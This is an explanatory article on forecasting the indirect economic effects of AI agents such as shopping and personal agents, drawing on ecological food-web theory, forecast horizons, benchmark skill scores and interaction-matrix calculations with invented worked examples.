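# Forecasting the indirect effects of many AI agents entering an economy

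## Background: indirect effects in ecology and AI agents in markets

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as buying, pricing, negotiating or writing code. When many agents enter an economy, they affect the people and firms they deal with, who then treat others differently. For example, a shop that loses customers to a cheaper rival orders less from its supplier, and the supplier cuts a shift. These indirect effects, which reach their target through someone else, can be larger than the direct effects and can run in the opposite direction. Ecologists have studied indirect effects for decades in food webs, the networks of species that eat one another.

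### The shrimp in Flathead Lake

In the 1960s and 1970s, fishery managers stocked lakes throughout western North America with a freshwater shrimp, *Mysis diluviana*, to feed salmon and trout. In Flathead Lake, Montana, the shrimp ate the zooplankton (tiny drifting animals) that kokanee salmon fed on, and the kokanee population collapsed. The Flathead Lake Biological Station (FLBS) reports in *Flathead Lake* that hundreds of bald eagles and bears that came to the salmon's spawning grounds each year lost a reliable source of food.

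The shrimp also harmed the kokanee by becoming food for one of their predators, the lake trout. Ellis, Stanford, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Long-term effects of a trophic cascade in a large lake ecosystem*, followed the lake's history over more than a century. Lake trout had been there for some 80 years before the shrimp, but they stayed scarce because they had little to eat in the deep water. Once the bottom-dwelling shrimp provided food there, the lake trout, which also eat fish such as kokanee, multiplied.

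A direct effect is one that a species or actor has on another with nothing in between. An indirect effect passes through at least one other species or actor. The net effect is the sum of the direct effect and all the indirect effects once the system has settled. The managers expected the shrimp to benefit the salmon directly, as food, but the net effect on the salmon was negative.

| Route | Signs of the links | Effect at the end of the route |
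|---|---|---|
| Shrimp → kokanee, as food | + | More kokanee (the plan) |
| Shrimp → zooplankton → kokanee | − then + | Fewer kokanee |
| Shrimp → lake trout → kokanee | + then − | Fewer kokanee |
| Shrimp → zooplankton → algae | − then − | More algae |

A plus in the table means more of one species leads to more of the next, and a minus means it leads to less. Multiplying the signs along a route gives its overall direction, so two minuses make a plus. For example, the shrimp ate the animals that ate the algae, and the algae increased.

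A single lake, with no similar uninvaded lake for comparison, is weak evidence that the shrimp caused the changes, but the timing strengthens it. In a 27-year record from Ellis and colleagues, algal growth rose by 21% in a single step when the shrimp invaded. It showed little trend before or after, although the nutrients flowing into the lake kept increasing. Flathead was also not an isolated case. *A lack of genetic diversity and minimal adaptive evolutionary divergence*, a genetic study of introduced *Mysis*, cites chronic declines of several fish species in multiple lakes in the decades after the shrimp arrived.

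### Chains and interaction modifications

Every indirect route in the table is a chain of population changes. For example, the shrimp reduce the zooplankton, and the scarcity of zooplankton reduces the salmon. Higashi and Nakajima (1995), in *Indirect Effects in Ecological Interaction Networks I. The Chain Rule Approach*, showed how to add up the effects of such chains. In their account, the effect along a route depends on the product of the direct effects on its links, and the total effect is the sum over all routes, including those that loop back to where they began.

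Loops can weaken or even reverse an effect. Higashi and Nakajima give the example of a farmer who attacks a crop pest. With fewer pests, the pest's predator has less food and declines, while the crop that the pest eats becomes more plentiful. Both changes help the pest recover, so the lasting reduction is smaller than the initial one. A slight change in who affects whom can even leave the farmer with more pests than before. The example is hypothetical, as are the other systems they apply the method to, so it shows that reversals can happen but not how often.

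Higashi and Nakajima also warn that a net effect close to the direct effect does not show that the indirect effects were small. Large indirect effects of opposite signs may have cancelled. A change that weakens one of the routes would then reveal the effect of the other.

In an interaction modification, a third species changes how strongly two others affect each other, without any population having to change first. A hawk overhead keeps mice in their burrows, so they eat less seed even though the hawk has caught none of them. The same thing can happen in a market. If shoppers start to use agents that check every seller in seconds, a discount at one shop takes more business from its rival than it used to, even though the shops and shoppers are the same.

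Interaction modifications are hard to forecast. A forecaster can calculate the effects of a chain from an interaction matrix, which lists every actor's direct effect on every other. But a matrix based only on who eats whom, or who trades with whom, has no entry for the hawk's effect on the seed. A large modification also changes the other entries, so calculations that use the old values no longer describe the system.

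### Pulse and press

Measuring a direct effect takes a different experiment from measuring a net effect. Bender, Case and Gilpin drew this distinction in a 1984 paper on perturbation experiments in ecology, and Higashi and Nakajima restate it. In a pulse perturbation, the experimenter makes a single brief change, such as removing a third of the snails from a pond, then leaves the system alone and watches it recover. In a press perturbation, the experimenter keeps up the change, for example by removing snails every week, until the system reaches a new steady state.

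A pulse reveals direct effects, provided that the experimenter looks early. Write *a*<sub>ij</sub> for the entry of the interaction matrix that gives the direct effect of species *j* on the growth rate of species *i*. Add a small amount *δ* of species *j* at one stroke to a system that was in a steady state. After a short time *t*, the abundance of species *i* has changed by approximately

*δ* × ( *a*<sub>ij</sub> *t* + ½ *t*² Σ<sub>k</sub> *a*<sub>ik</sub> *a*<sub>kj</sub> ).

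The first term is the direct effect. The second is the sum of every two-step route from *j* through some species *k* to *i*, including the effects that *i* and *j* have on themselves. It grows with the square of time, so it is negligible at first but later becomes comparable to the first term. In a hypothetical example with time in weeks, the direct effect is −0.2 and the two-step routes add up to +0.3. The two-step routes offset less than a tenth of the direct change after a tenth of a week, and three-quarters of it after a full week, when longer routes also begin to matter.

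The change measured after a press, once the system has settled, is the net effect, which combines direct and indirect effects. For a small press, this is given by the net-effects matrix, the negative inverse of the interaction matrix. The experimenter cannot separate the direct and indirect effects from that one number. Someone who knew only that shrimp were introduced into Flathead Lake and that kokanee salmon vanished could not tell whether the shrimp had competed with the salmon, fed the salmon's predators or done both.

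A trial of AI agents that lasts a week and then stops is a pulse, so it can measure quite well how agents affect the people they deal with, but it will miss most of the effects a permanent release has on everyone else.

### Why a lasting release of agents is a press

Companies release agents intending to keep them in use, and in late 2026 the number of agents is growing quickly. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, on September 8. Fox Business reported in *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* that it can send emails, book travel, sell a car and get a bill lowered. By October 21, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026).

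The number of Muse accounts overstates how many people use it. A few weeks after the launch, a little over 3 million people a week gave Muse at least one instruction, according to internal figures that The Information described in *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that about a quarter of those who had set up Muse used it daily, as Сизов (2026) reported in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. With 10 million users, that would be about 2.5 million people a day, in two countries, using an agent that can spend money.

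OpenAI's rival product, Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts its user connects. OpenAI launched it in September for subscribers who pay $100 a month. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI extended Dots to the $20 tier and to Europe on December 2, but did not say how many people use it.

These releases are like a press in that nobody plans to withdraw the agents and let the economy recover. But ecologists define a press at a fixed level, and the number of agents is still rising. Zuckerberg said that Meta was building the computing capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years. A calculated net effect therefore describes where an economy would settle if the number of agents stopped at some level, and forecasters have to state that level.

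Introducing *Mysis* shrimp into a lake is also harder to undo than deploying AI agents. Nobody has found a practical way to remove the shrimp, whereas a company can switch its agents off. But switching them off would not by itself bring back a shop that had closed while they were running.

### The case for new methods of prediction

Two papers from 2025 argue that current methods will not be enough to predict or steer agents on this scale. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a chapter for a handbook on the economics of AI, Hadfield and Koh (2025) think economists cannot simply apply their models of human buyers and sellers to AI agents. Economists know too little about how agents behave, and what they do know may not hold for the next generation of models. Developers cannot be sure what goals their agents are pursuing. Small differences between agents and humans that are harmless in a single transaction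 can grow large once everyone has adjusted to everyone else.

Hadfield and Koh's example of a personal shopping agent shows how that last step works. No user can spell out every preference, so the agent sometimes buys the wrong thing, and its owner is directly worse off. But if many agents err in the same direction, they shift demand and change prices, even for people who have never used an agent. Hadfield and Koh note that this would not happen if two conditions both held: each buyer is too small to move the price, and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. The second condition could easily fail if millions of people use copies of the same agent.

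The resulting change in prices can help buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' mistaken choices push market prices down, which can leave consumers better off even after the cost of the mistakes. As in Flathead Lake, the net effect can have the opposite sign to the direct effect. This result is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured it in a market with agents.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) approach the question from computer science. They expect agents to form their own layer of markets, and they define permeability as how much that layer and the human economy can influence each other. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse of share prices. They argue that a similar crash in a highly permeable agent economy could spread to the human economy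 and cause widespread financial harm.

Tomašev and colleagues give two reasons why the older methods may fail. First, each agent's behaviour changes that of others, directly or indirectly, so the system keeps changing while researchers study it. Second, many different people and organisations control the agents, so no single party can see the whole system. Methods that were designed for small groups of agents, or that assume researchers can inspect each agent's internal state, may therefore not work for such systems. The argument is about governing agents, but it seems to apply to forecasting the agents' effects too, because a forecaster needs the same view of the whole system that a regulator lacks.

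Neither paper tests a forecast. Some of the evidence in Hadfield and Koh is also out of date, since the poor economic reasoning scores they quote come from 2024 models, which much stronger ones have replaced. Their point about small differences does not depend on those scores, because capable agents that differ slightly from people would cause the same problem.

### How far an economy resembles a food web

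The two systems are most alike in structure. Both consist of many actors, most of whom directly affect only a few others, and in both the effects eventually return to the actors that caused them. Agents that find a cheap seller send it so many orders that it raises its price or runs out of stock, and the agents then go elsewhere, much as the farmer's pest recovers once its predators have dwindled. Higashi and Nakajima's mathematics applies to any system of quantities that influence one another's rates of change and return to a steady state after a small disturbance. In an economy, the quantities could be sales, wages and the number of firms in a trade. The steady state is the more doubtful assumption, given how Tomašev and colleagues describe agent systems.

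The comparison with ecosystems fits less well when effects spread through prices. Effects in a lake have to spread through species eating, competing with or frightening one another. A price change affects every buyer and seller in the market at once, including those who do not trade with each other. An interaction matrix that listed only trading partners would omit most of these links. One remedy is to give the price its own row and column, as though it were another actor.

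Contracts and laws have no real counterpart in a food web either. A supply contract can keep a buyer and a seller together for a year after one of them wants to leave, so an effect may be invisible for months and then appear all at once when the contract comes up for renewal. Courts and legislatures can also change the links between market participants. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents lack the identity and registration systems that human commerce relies on, and that rules on who is liable for an agent's actions probably still have to be written. Any forecast made before those rules exist has to include assumptions about them.

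The biggest difference between the two cases is that firms can anticipate a change and prepare for it, as the kokanee could not when the shrimp arrived. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, and a business can raise its prices to cover that fee before it first has to pay it. People and agents will also keep adjusting after a release, which changes the direct effects. Some firms have responded even before a release. On the day Muse appeared, Axios noted in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that the restaurant-booking service Resy had already made clear that it would delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. A forecaster who used launch day as the baseline would have counted Resy's response as part of the undisturbed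 market.

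## Stating what is to be forecast and how far ahead

Nobody could show that the claim "agents will raise employment" was wrong, because it doesn't specify which agents, whose employment, by when or compared with what. The guide *‘Operationalizable’ questions* recommends the psychologist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it outright. A clairvoyant would struggle to say whether the United States will decline as a world power, because it is unclear what counts as decline, but could say whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

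### Release, outcome and baseline

A forecaster should first state what the released agents do and how many are in use. Muse has about three times as many accounts as weekly users, so a forecast "for 10 million users" could describe two very different releases, depending on whether it counts accounts or weekly users. It is safer to define the size of the release by what the agents do, such as the share of online purchases they make. That share is then a condition of the forecast. If the condition is 10% and agents make only 2% of purchases, nobody should count the forecast as right or wrong.

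Making a forecast conditional on a given level of AI capability also separates disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to an economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI experts, accurate forecasters and the public. The experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do, and less because they expected AI to progress at different speeds. An unconditional forecast combines both beliefs, so if it fails, nobody can tell which one was wrong.

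The forecaster next has to define the outcome. "Employment" can mean the number of people with a job, the share of adults who have one or the hours they work. A shop that keeps all its staff but cuts their shifts changes only the hours. The forecaster also has to choose between a total, such as all retail jobs in a country, and individual trades or firms, which are often harder to forecast. Statistical offices revise their figures for months, so the forecast should name the publication that will be used to judge it. Even the meaning of ordinary words can be disputed. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a disagreement over "regularly sell" and "restaurant" that an arbiter had to settle.

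The baseline is the level from which the forecaster measures the change. Suppose employment in a trade was growing by 2% a year, and grows by 1% in the year after agents arrive. Employment is then higher than the year before, but about 1% lower than it would have been without the agents. Only the second comparison gives the effect of the release, but nobody can observe the economy without the agents once they have arrived. The forecaster has to name a substitute, such as similar towns that get the agents later. A forecaster who uses the earlier level instead should take it from before firms such as Resy began to react.

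### Direction, size or ranking

A forecast of whether a quantity will rise or fall may be enough for a regulator deciding whether a release needs a closer look, but a government that has to pay for retraining needs to know by how much. If the retraining budget is already fixed, a ranking of trades by how many jobs they will lose is enough to divide it up, and the ranking can be right even when every estimate of job losses is wrong.

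Each type of forecast needs its own score. For directions, this could be the share that turn out right; for sizes, the average error; and for rankings, the correlation between the predicted and actual order. A high score can still reflect little skill. If employment rises in eight years out of ten, someone who always forecasts a rise is right 80% of the time, so a model that is right 75% of the time is less accurate than that simple rule.

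### The forecast horizon

Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they reach. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to measure how far ahead a forecast remains useful. It requires a measure of forecast quality, called forecast proficiency, and a threshold below which a forecast is no longer useful. The forecast horizon is the time at which average proficiency falls below that threshold. A model with uncertain inputs produces many possible forecasts, each with its own horizon, so the paper recommends also reporting the spread of these horizons.

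One of their case studies uses the Ricker model, a simple equation for how a population changes from one generation to the next. They chose settings that make it chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow quickly. One run served as the truth, and another, with a slightly wrong growth rate or starting population, served as the forecast. The correlation between the two started near 1, fell below the threshold of 0.5, and was near zero within 30 generations. When the growth rate was very uncertain, knowing the starting population more precisely did not extend the horizon. Chance births and deaths in the "true" population made the horizon very short, however good the forecaster's inputs were.

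Another case study uses real plankton from the Baltic Sea, which researchers kept in a laboratory tank for about eight years and sampled 690 times. A neural network accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in the short term, but the populations were predictable only 15 to 30 days ahead. Petchey and colleagues set a threshold of 60% and calculated a separate horizon for each of ten groups of organisms and two nutrients. Groups with more links to others in the food web had somewhat shorter horizons, although the evidence was weak (the lowest p-value was 0.055).

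The same method can be applied to an economy, but the horizons in days and generations can't, because they depend on how fast plankton and model populations grow. The warning about thresholds also applies, since both thresholds were arbitrary. For practical forecasts, Petchey and colleagues suggest that the people who will use the forecast choose the threshold before anyone makes a prediction.

They also give a rule of thumb for chaotic systems. If an initial error *δ*<sub>0</sub> grows exponentially at rate *λ*, it reaches the largest tolerable error *Δ* after a time of about

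*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*<sub>0</sub>).

If errors double every quarter, an initial error of half a percentage point grows to four points after three quarters. Halving the initial error, which might take a far larger survey, delays reaching four points by only one quarter.

A forecast horizon can also be measured in something other than time. Petchey and colleagues give the example of a forecast that is useful for up to 5 °C of warming but no further. For agents, the equivalent would be their share of trade. A model fitted when agents make 2% of purchases might still work at 10% and fail at 50%, whether the economy reaches those levels in one year or in ten.

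### Potential, absolute and relative limits

Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *The ecological forecast limit revisited*, point out that a horizon depends on what the forecaster compares the forecast with. They distinguish three versions of the horizon, which they call forecast limits.

| Limit | What stands for the truth | When the forecast stops being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | Simulations from the same model | It is no more informative than the model's own long-run range |
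| Absolute | Observations | Its error exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance |
| Relative | Observations | A simple benchmark does as well |

The potential limit is how long a model could predict a world that worked exactly as the model does. A forecaster can calculate it before any agents are released, because the calculation needs no observations. It is a best case, since a real economy will also differ from the model. Wesselkamp and colleagues give an example with a non-chaotic Ricker model, in which a single forecast reached its limit after nine generations. When they repeated the forecast from many starting times, the limits averaged 16 generations, give or take 12. With a spread that wide, a forecaster can learn very little from the limit of a single run.

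Their example of an absolute limit is a model of tree growth at 269 sites in the city forest of Freiburg, Germany. The tolerance was the difference between one class of timber yield and the next, and the average forecast for Douglas fir failed it from the start. With a tolerance of two classes, the forecasts for three of the five species stayed acceptable to the end of the simulation. The "observations" were partly reconstructed from standard growth tables, so the example is weak evidence about the quality of the forest model, but it shows how much a forecast horizon can depend on the choice of tolerance.

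For the relative limit, they compared forecasts of soil temperature at a station in southern France with the average of past measurements. The forecasts were more accurate for an average of six hours near the surface and about 11 days at depths of 20 to 30 centimetres. All these limits depend on the model as much as on the soil or the forest, so a different model of the same system would probably have a different limit.

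### Why a forecast has to beat a simple benchmark

A forecast can look accurate just because the outcome hardly moves. If unemployment has stayed within half a point of 4% for years, a model that comes within half a point has shown nothing. The usual remedy is to compare the model with a benchmark, a forecast that takes almost no knowledge to make. "No change" repeats the last observed value, and the long-run average ignores recent events altogether. The model's skill at *h* quarters ahead is then

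skill(*h*) = 1 − (model's average error at *h*) / (benchmark's average error at *h*).

A skill of 1 means the forecasts are perfect, a skill of zero means the model is no better than the benchmark, and a negative skill means it is worse.

The harder benchmark to beat depends on the outcome being forecast. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, recommend the long-run average for quantities that keep returning to it, such as growth rates, and "no change" for those that drift. They used the long-run average to test professional forecasts for the G7 countries and the euro area between 1996 and 2016. GDP growth forecasts were informative for only about two quarters ahead. Inflation forecasts were informative for about three, partly because an annual inflation rate includes quarters that have already happened. Breitung and Knüppel warn that their tests can miss weak skill,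 so the true horizons may be somewhat longer.

Changes announced in advance were an exception. When Breitung and Knüppel included the periods around large changes in Japan's sales tax, inflation forecasts there were informative at least six quarters ahead. An announced release of agents might also be easier to forecast, but probably not by as much. Forecasters can work out how a tax rise feeds into prices with simple arithmetic, and nobody has a similar rule for agents.

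Ecologists have found simple benchmarks just as hard to beat. *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?* (Olsson, Carey and colleagues, 2025) analysed a year of forecasts for seven American lakes, each reaching up to 30 days ahead. Only 10 of the 29 models for water temperature did better than the average for the time of year. A forecast of no change was the stronger benchmark for the first three days, and the seasonal average was after that. Most of the successful models had lost their advantage by 15 to 25 days ahead.

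The most skilful forecasts were for lakes where conditions had departed furthest from the past, because the seasonal average did badly there. Similarly, after a large release of agents, an average from earlier years could become easy to beat, even for a model that had the agents' effects wrong. A more demanding benchmark would be the same model without the agents. If including them does not reduce the error, the forecaster has learned nothing about their effects.

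### An invented example

The figures below are invented. A forecaster has tested a model of annual growth in a region's retail employment by starting it at many past dates and comparing its forecasts with what happened. The table gives the average size of the error in percentage points.

| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
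| "No change" | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Long-run average | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A council that can tolerate an average error of one point can use the model to forecast two quarters ahead, and a wholesaler that can tolerate 1.5 points can use it to forecast four. The model is more accurate than the long-run average up to five quarters ahead, and more accurate than a forecast of "no change" up to six.

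All four answers are correct, but the last makes the model look better than it is. Although the model beats a forecast of "no change" at six quarters, the long-run average is more accurate than both. The model's skill against that average falls from 0.3 at four quarters to −0.15 at six. A forecaster who reports a single relative horizon should therefore compare the model with the stronger benchmark at each distance, which here gives a horizon of five quarters.

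Even five quarters may be too far ahead to forecast the effects of a release of agents. The past dates in the test did not include such a release, so the errors in the table were measured in ordinary times.

### From a vague claim to a testable forecast

Suppose that the same forecaster wants to turn "agents will raise employment" into something testable in December 2026. In this invented case, a company will open its shopping agent to residents of 40 towns in January 2027, and to residents of 40 similar towns two years later. The forecast could read:

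> If the agent makes at least 10% of residents' online purchases in the first 40 towns throughout the second half of 2027, there is a 35% probability that the first official figures will show the number of people working in shops growing more in those towns than in the other 40 between the first quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2028.

The population is shop workers in the 40 towns, and the outcome is growth in their number. The later towns provide the baseline, assuming the agents have little effect there before 2029. The end date is five quarters away, which is as far ahead as the model forecasts. An earlier end date would make forecasting easier but could miss slower indirect effects.

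The probability has to be a number because words are too imprecise. *Revolutionizing the interviewing of alpha pundits* (2015) describes a forecasting project that had readers translate well-known commentators' phrases, such as a "serious possibility" of global deflation, into probabilities. The phrases often had a wide range of possible meanings.

A single result cannot show whether 35% was a good estimate, because employment will either grow more in the first 40 towns or it will not. It takes about 80 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster whose predictions come true 70% of the time from one whose predictions come true 60% of the time, and even then the gap is only twice the sampling error. The forecaster could get more questions from the same release by forecasting bakeries, bookshops and delivery firms separately. But one surprise, such as a recession, could make all those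 forecasts wrong at once, so 80 forecasts about one release are weaker evidence of skill than 80 independent ones.

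## Working out net effects from direct ones

A forecaster can arrive at a probability such as 35% by estimating how strongly the people, firms and agents directly affect one another, then calculating where those effects would leave the economy once it has settled. The calculation is short. Most of the work is deciding who belongs in the interaction matrix and finding numbers to put in it.

### Listing the actors and filling in the matrix

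Each row and column of the matrix stands for one actor, such as a trade or a type of firm. In *Interaction Matrices as Unifying Tools for Navigating Ecological Complexity*, Terry, Tabi and colleagues point out that natural communities rarely have a clear edge. Even a pond has visitors that connect it to other ponds. Economies have the same problem, since a town's freelancers may work for firms on another continent.

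The size of the groups is also a compromise. Larger groups leave fewer direct effects to estimate, since ten actors have 90 possible direct effects on one another and 100 actors have 9,900, but a row that covers all retailers hides the difference between a bakery and a supermarket. Soil ecologists group species that share the same prey and predators. *Press perturbations and indirect effects in real food webs* (Montoya, Woodward and colleagues, 2009) analyses nine food webs, and in seven of them each row stands for such a group. The equivalent for an economy would be to group firms that have the same suppliers and customers.

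The matrix usually doesn't include the agents. If the forecast takes their number as given, the forecaster lists their direct effects on the residents (everyone in the economy before the release) in a separate table. But if their number depends on the residents, for instance because firms adopt more agents when freelancers raise their rates, the agents need their own row and column in the matrix.

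Terry and colleagues describe three ways to fill in a matrix. A researcher can derive the entries from theory, estimate them from how populations change over time, or observe interactions, such as a bee's visits to a flower, and convert them into effects on growth. Economists have plenty of data for the third method because firms record their payments. But a record that a firm paid freelancers €1 million does not show how much more it would pay them if it grew.

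Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues (2013), in *How to predict community responses to perturbations*, split each entry into two parts that are easier to measure, a turnover rate and an elasticity. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Economists routinely estimate elasticities. Suppose firms' orders create new freelance work each year equal to 50% of the existing amount, and these orders rise by 0.8% when firms grow by 1%. Then 1% growth among firms adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 percentage points to the annual growth rate of freelance work.

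Experiments that run too long can give the wrong sign for a direct effect. *Unraveling the temporal dependence of ecological interaction measures* (Aguilar, Suweis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a model of yeast fitted to laboratory data. The yeast grows on galactose, a sugar, and can also feed on ethanol. A little extra ethanol at the start makes the yeast grow faster, but the yeast then runs out of galactose sooner and has to live on ethanol alone, which supports slower growth. Someone who measured growth only at that point would conclude that ethanol harms yeast.

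Aguilar and colleagues also reanalysed a 28-day experiment on three species of grasshopper. The original study had used only the final day's measurements. Many of the estimated effects changed sign during the experiment, although noise may explain some of these changes. They recommend collecting many short series of measurements instead of a few long ones.

### Matrices that share a name

Ecologists have used the term "community matrix" for several different tables. This has made the theory harder to apply in conservation, according to *Characterizing species interactions to understand press perturbations* (Novak, Yeakel and colleagues, 2016). A forecaster can convert one table into another by a simple scaling, but has to know which table a set of numbers came from.

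Suppose a town has 200 bakeries, and each new supermarket lowers their growth rate by 0.1 percentage points a year. One version of the matrix records the effect on growth per bakery, which is −0.001. Another, the Jacobian matrix, records the effect on the whole trade, which is −0.001 × 200 = −0.2 bakeries a year. In symbols, if *N*<sub>i</sub> is the size of trade *i* and *α*<sub>ij</sub> is the effect of *j* on its growth per member, then

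*J*<sub>ij</sub> = *N*<sub>i</sub> *α*<sub>ij</sub>.

A third version, the alpha matrix, expresses each effect relative to the actor's own growth and the limits it places on itself.

If the table for the agents gives effects per firm while the matrix gives effects on whole trades, the calculation gives too much weight to the agents' effects on small trades. Agents affect many trades at once, helping some and harming others, so the wrong weights can change a predicted gain into a predicted loss.

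### A matrix for a simulated stock market

Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, estimated an interaction matrix for three trading strategies in a simulated market with one stock and one bond. Value investors buy the stock when it is cheap relative to its expected dividends, trend followers buy when its price has been rising, and noise traders buy and sell mostly at random. The paper treats the wealth invested in a strategy as its population and the strategy's average return as its growth rate.

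The table's entries are finite differences, because a simulation has no formula to differentiate. Each entry is the change in a strategy's average return divided by the small change in one strategy's share of wealth that caused it. The entries were calculated near the market's equilibrium, where all three strategies earn the same return. Dividing an entry by 100 gives the change in return for a rise of one percentage point in the share.

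| Change in the return of | More noise traders | More value investors | More trend followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.89 | +0.89 | +0.82 |
| Value investors | +26.6 | −10.6 | +22.4 |
| Trend followers | +11.1 | +15.2 | −19.3 |

Each strategy reduces its own return as it grows, an effect traders call crowding. All the other entries are positive, because too much money in any one strategy distorts prices in ways traders using the other two can exploit.

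The entries in the matrix depend on how wealth is divided among the strategies. When Scholl and colleagues repeated the estimate with value investors holding 55% of the wealth, the effect of trend followers on value investors changed from +22.4 to −1.89. Releasing enough trading agents to shift wealth between strategies would therefore change the matrix that the forecast relies on.

Wealth shares also add up to 100%, so one can rise only if another falls. A forecaster who treated the three shares as independent would wrongly conclude from the table that the market has no stable steady state. When the calculation includes the constraint, the market does settle. The same caution applies to any matrix of market shares.

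Even with a correct matrix, the steady state describes this market only loosely, because chance often left the wealth shares more than 20% away from it after 200 simulated years. Estimating a similar matrix for a real market would require records of who traded with whom, which few researchers can obtain. Scholl and colleagues suggest that regulators could do this more easily, since they may be able to see every participant's balance sheet.

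### The formula for newcomers

Let **J** be the Jacobian matrix of direct effects among the residents, and let **K** hold the direct effects of one unit of newcomers on each resident. Before the release, the economy is in a steady state, so no resident is growing or shrinking. A small number of newcomers, Δ*Y*, then changes the residents' growth by **K**Δ*Y*. The residents' sizes change in response by some amount Δ**X**, which alters their growth by a further **J**Δ**X**. The economy has settled again when the two changes cancel:

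**J**Δ**X** + **K**Δ*Y* = 0.

Solving for Δ**X** and dividing by Δ*Y* gives the net effect of one unit of newcomers on each resident:

**I** = −**J**<sup>−1</sup>**K**.

Here **J**<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the matrix **J**. Aufderheide and colleagues derive the formula for species arriving in a food web but note that it works for any press. For a drought, **K** would hold the drought's direct effect on each species.

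The net-effects matrix, −**J**<sup>−1</sup>, does not depend on the newcomers. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the eventual change in resident *i* when the growth of resident *j* is permanently raised by one unit. A forecaster who has calculated it for a local economy can reuse it for shopping agents, coding agents or a new tax by replacing only **K**.

The formula holds for small changes near a stable equilibrium. It assumes that every effect is linear, so doubling the number of agents exactly doubles the effect. Forecasting the effects of large releases requires other methods.

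### Freelancers and client firms

In this invented example, a region has two resident groups, freelancers and the firms that hire them. The forecaster measures each group as a percentage change from its size before the agents' release, and measures time in years. One unit of agents can do 1% of the region's office work.

| Direct effect on | Freelancers | Firms | Agents (**K**) |
|---|---|---|---|
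| Freelancers | −1 | *a* = +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Firms | *b* = +0.2 | −1 | +0.6 |

The agents take work from freelancers (−0.4) and help firms (+0.6). Firms that grow hire more freelancers (+0.5), and more freelance work helps firms (+0.2). The entries of −1 mean that each resident tends to return to its normal level. For example, if freelance work is 1% above its normal level, this effect alone makes it shrink by one percentage point a year.

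For a two-by-two matrix, the formula gives

freelancers: (−0.4 + 0.6*a*) / (1 − *ab*) = −0.1 / 0.9 ≈ −0.11

firms: (0.6 − 0.4*b*) / (1 − *ab*) = 0.52 / 0.9 ≈ +0.58.

Freelance work eventually falls by 0.11% for each unit of agents, about a quarter of what the direct effect alone would suggest. A forecaster who left the firms out of the matrix would predict a fall of 0.4%.

If firms respond more strongly and *a* is 0.8, the net effect on freelancers becomes 0.08 / 0.84, or about +0.10. The agents take as much work from freelancers as before, but the firms they help now hire enough freelancers to more than offset the loss. The sign changes when *a* passes two-thirds, so a forecaster who measured *a* as 0.5 when it was really 0.7 would predict a net loss for freelancers instead of a gain.

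The formula also returns an answer when the economy is unstable, but that answer is meaningless. Suppose *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.6. Freelancers and firms then reinforce each other more strongly than they damp themselves, so any small disturbance grows and the economy never settles. The formula still returns −4 for freelancers. The test for stability in the two-resident example is that *ab* is less than 1. For a larger matrix, every eigenvalue of **J** must have a negative real part, which standard software can check.

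### Adding up the paths

The formula gives one number for each resident. Multiplying the direct effects along each path and adding up the products, as Higashi and Nakajima do, gives the same number and shows how much each path contributes. These are the shortest paths from the agents to freelancers when *a* is 0.5.

| Links | Path | Strength | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents → freelancers | −0.4 | −0.40 |
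| 2 | Agents → firms → freelancers | +0.3 | −0.10 |
| 3 | Agents → freelancers → firms → freelancers | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| 4 | Agents → firms → freelancers → firms → freelancers | +0.03 | −0.11 |

All the longer paths together change the total by only about 0.001.

To write this for any number of residents, let **A** be the matrix of effects between different residents, with zeros on the diagonal, and let **1** be the identity matrix, which leaves everything it multiplies unchanged. When every resident damps itself at −1, the net-effects matrix is

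(**1** − **A**)<sup>−1</sup> = **1** + **A** + **A**² + **A**³ + …

The term **A**² contains all the two-link paths between residents, **A**³ all the three-link paths, and so on. If the damping differs between residents, the forecaster first has to divide each effect on a resident by the strength of that resident's damping (Zelnik, Galiana and colleagues, 2024, *How collectively integrated are ecological communities?*). Otherwise paths of different lengths have different units and cannot be added.

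Economists call the same sum the Leontief inverse, after Wassily Leontief, who used it to trace orders through an economy. Here, **A** holds the inputs each industry needs per euro of output. For example, €100 of new furniture orders might lead to €40 of timber orders, which lead to €8 of orders for saws and fuel, and so on. The Leontief inverse adds up all these rounds to give the total output needed to meet the original orders.

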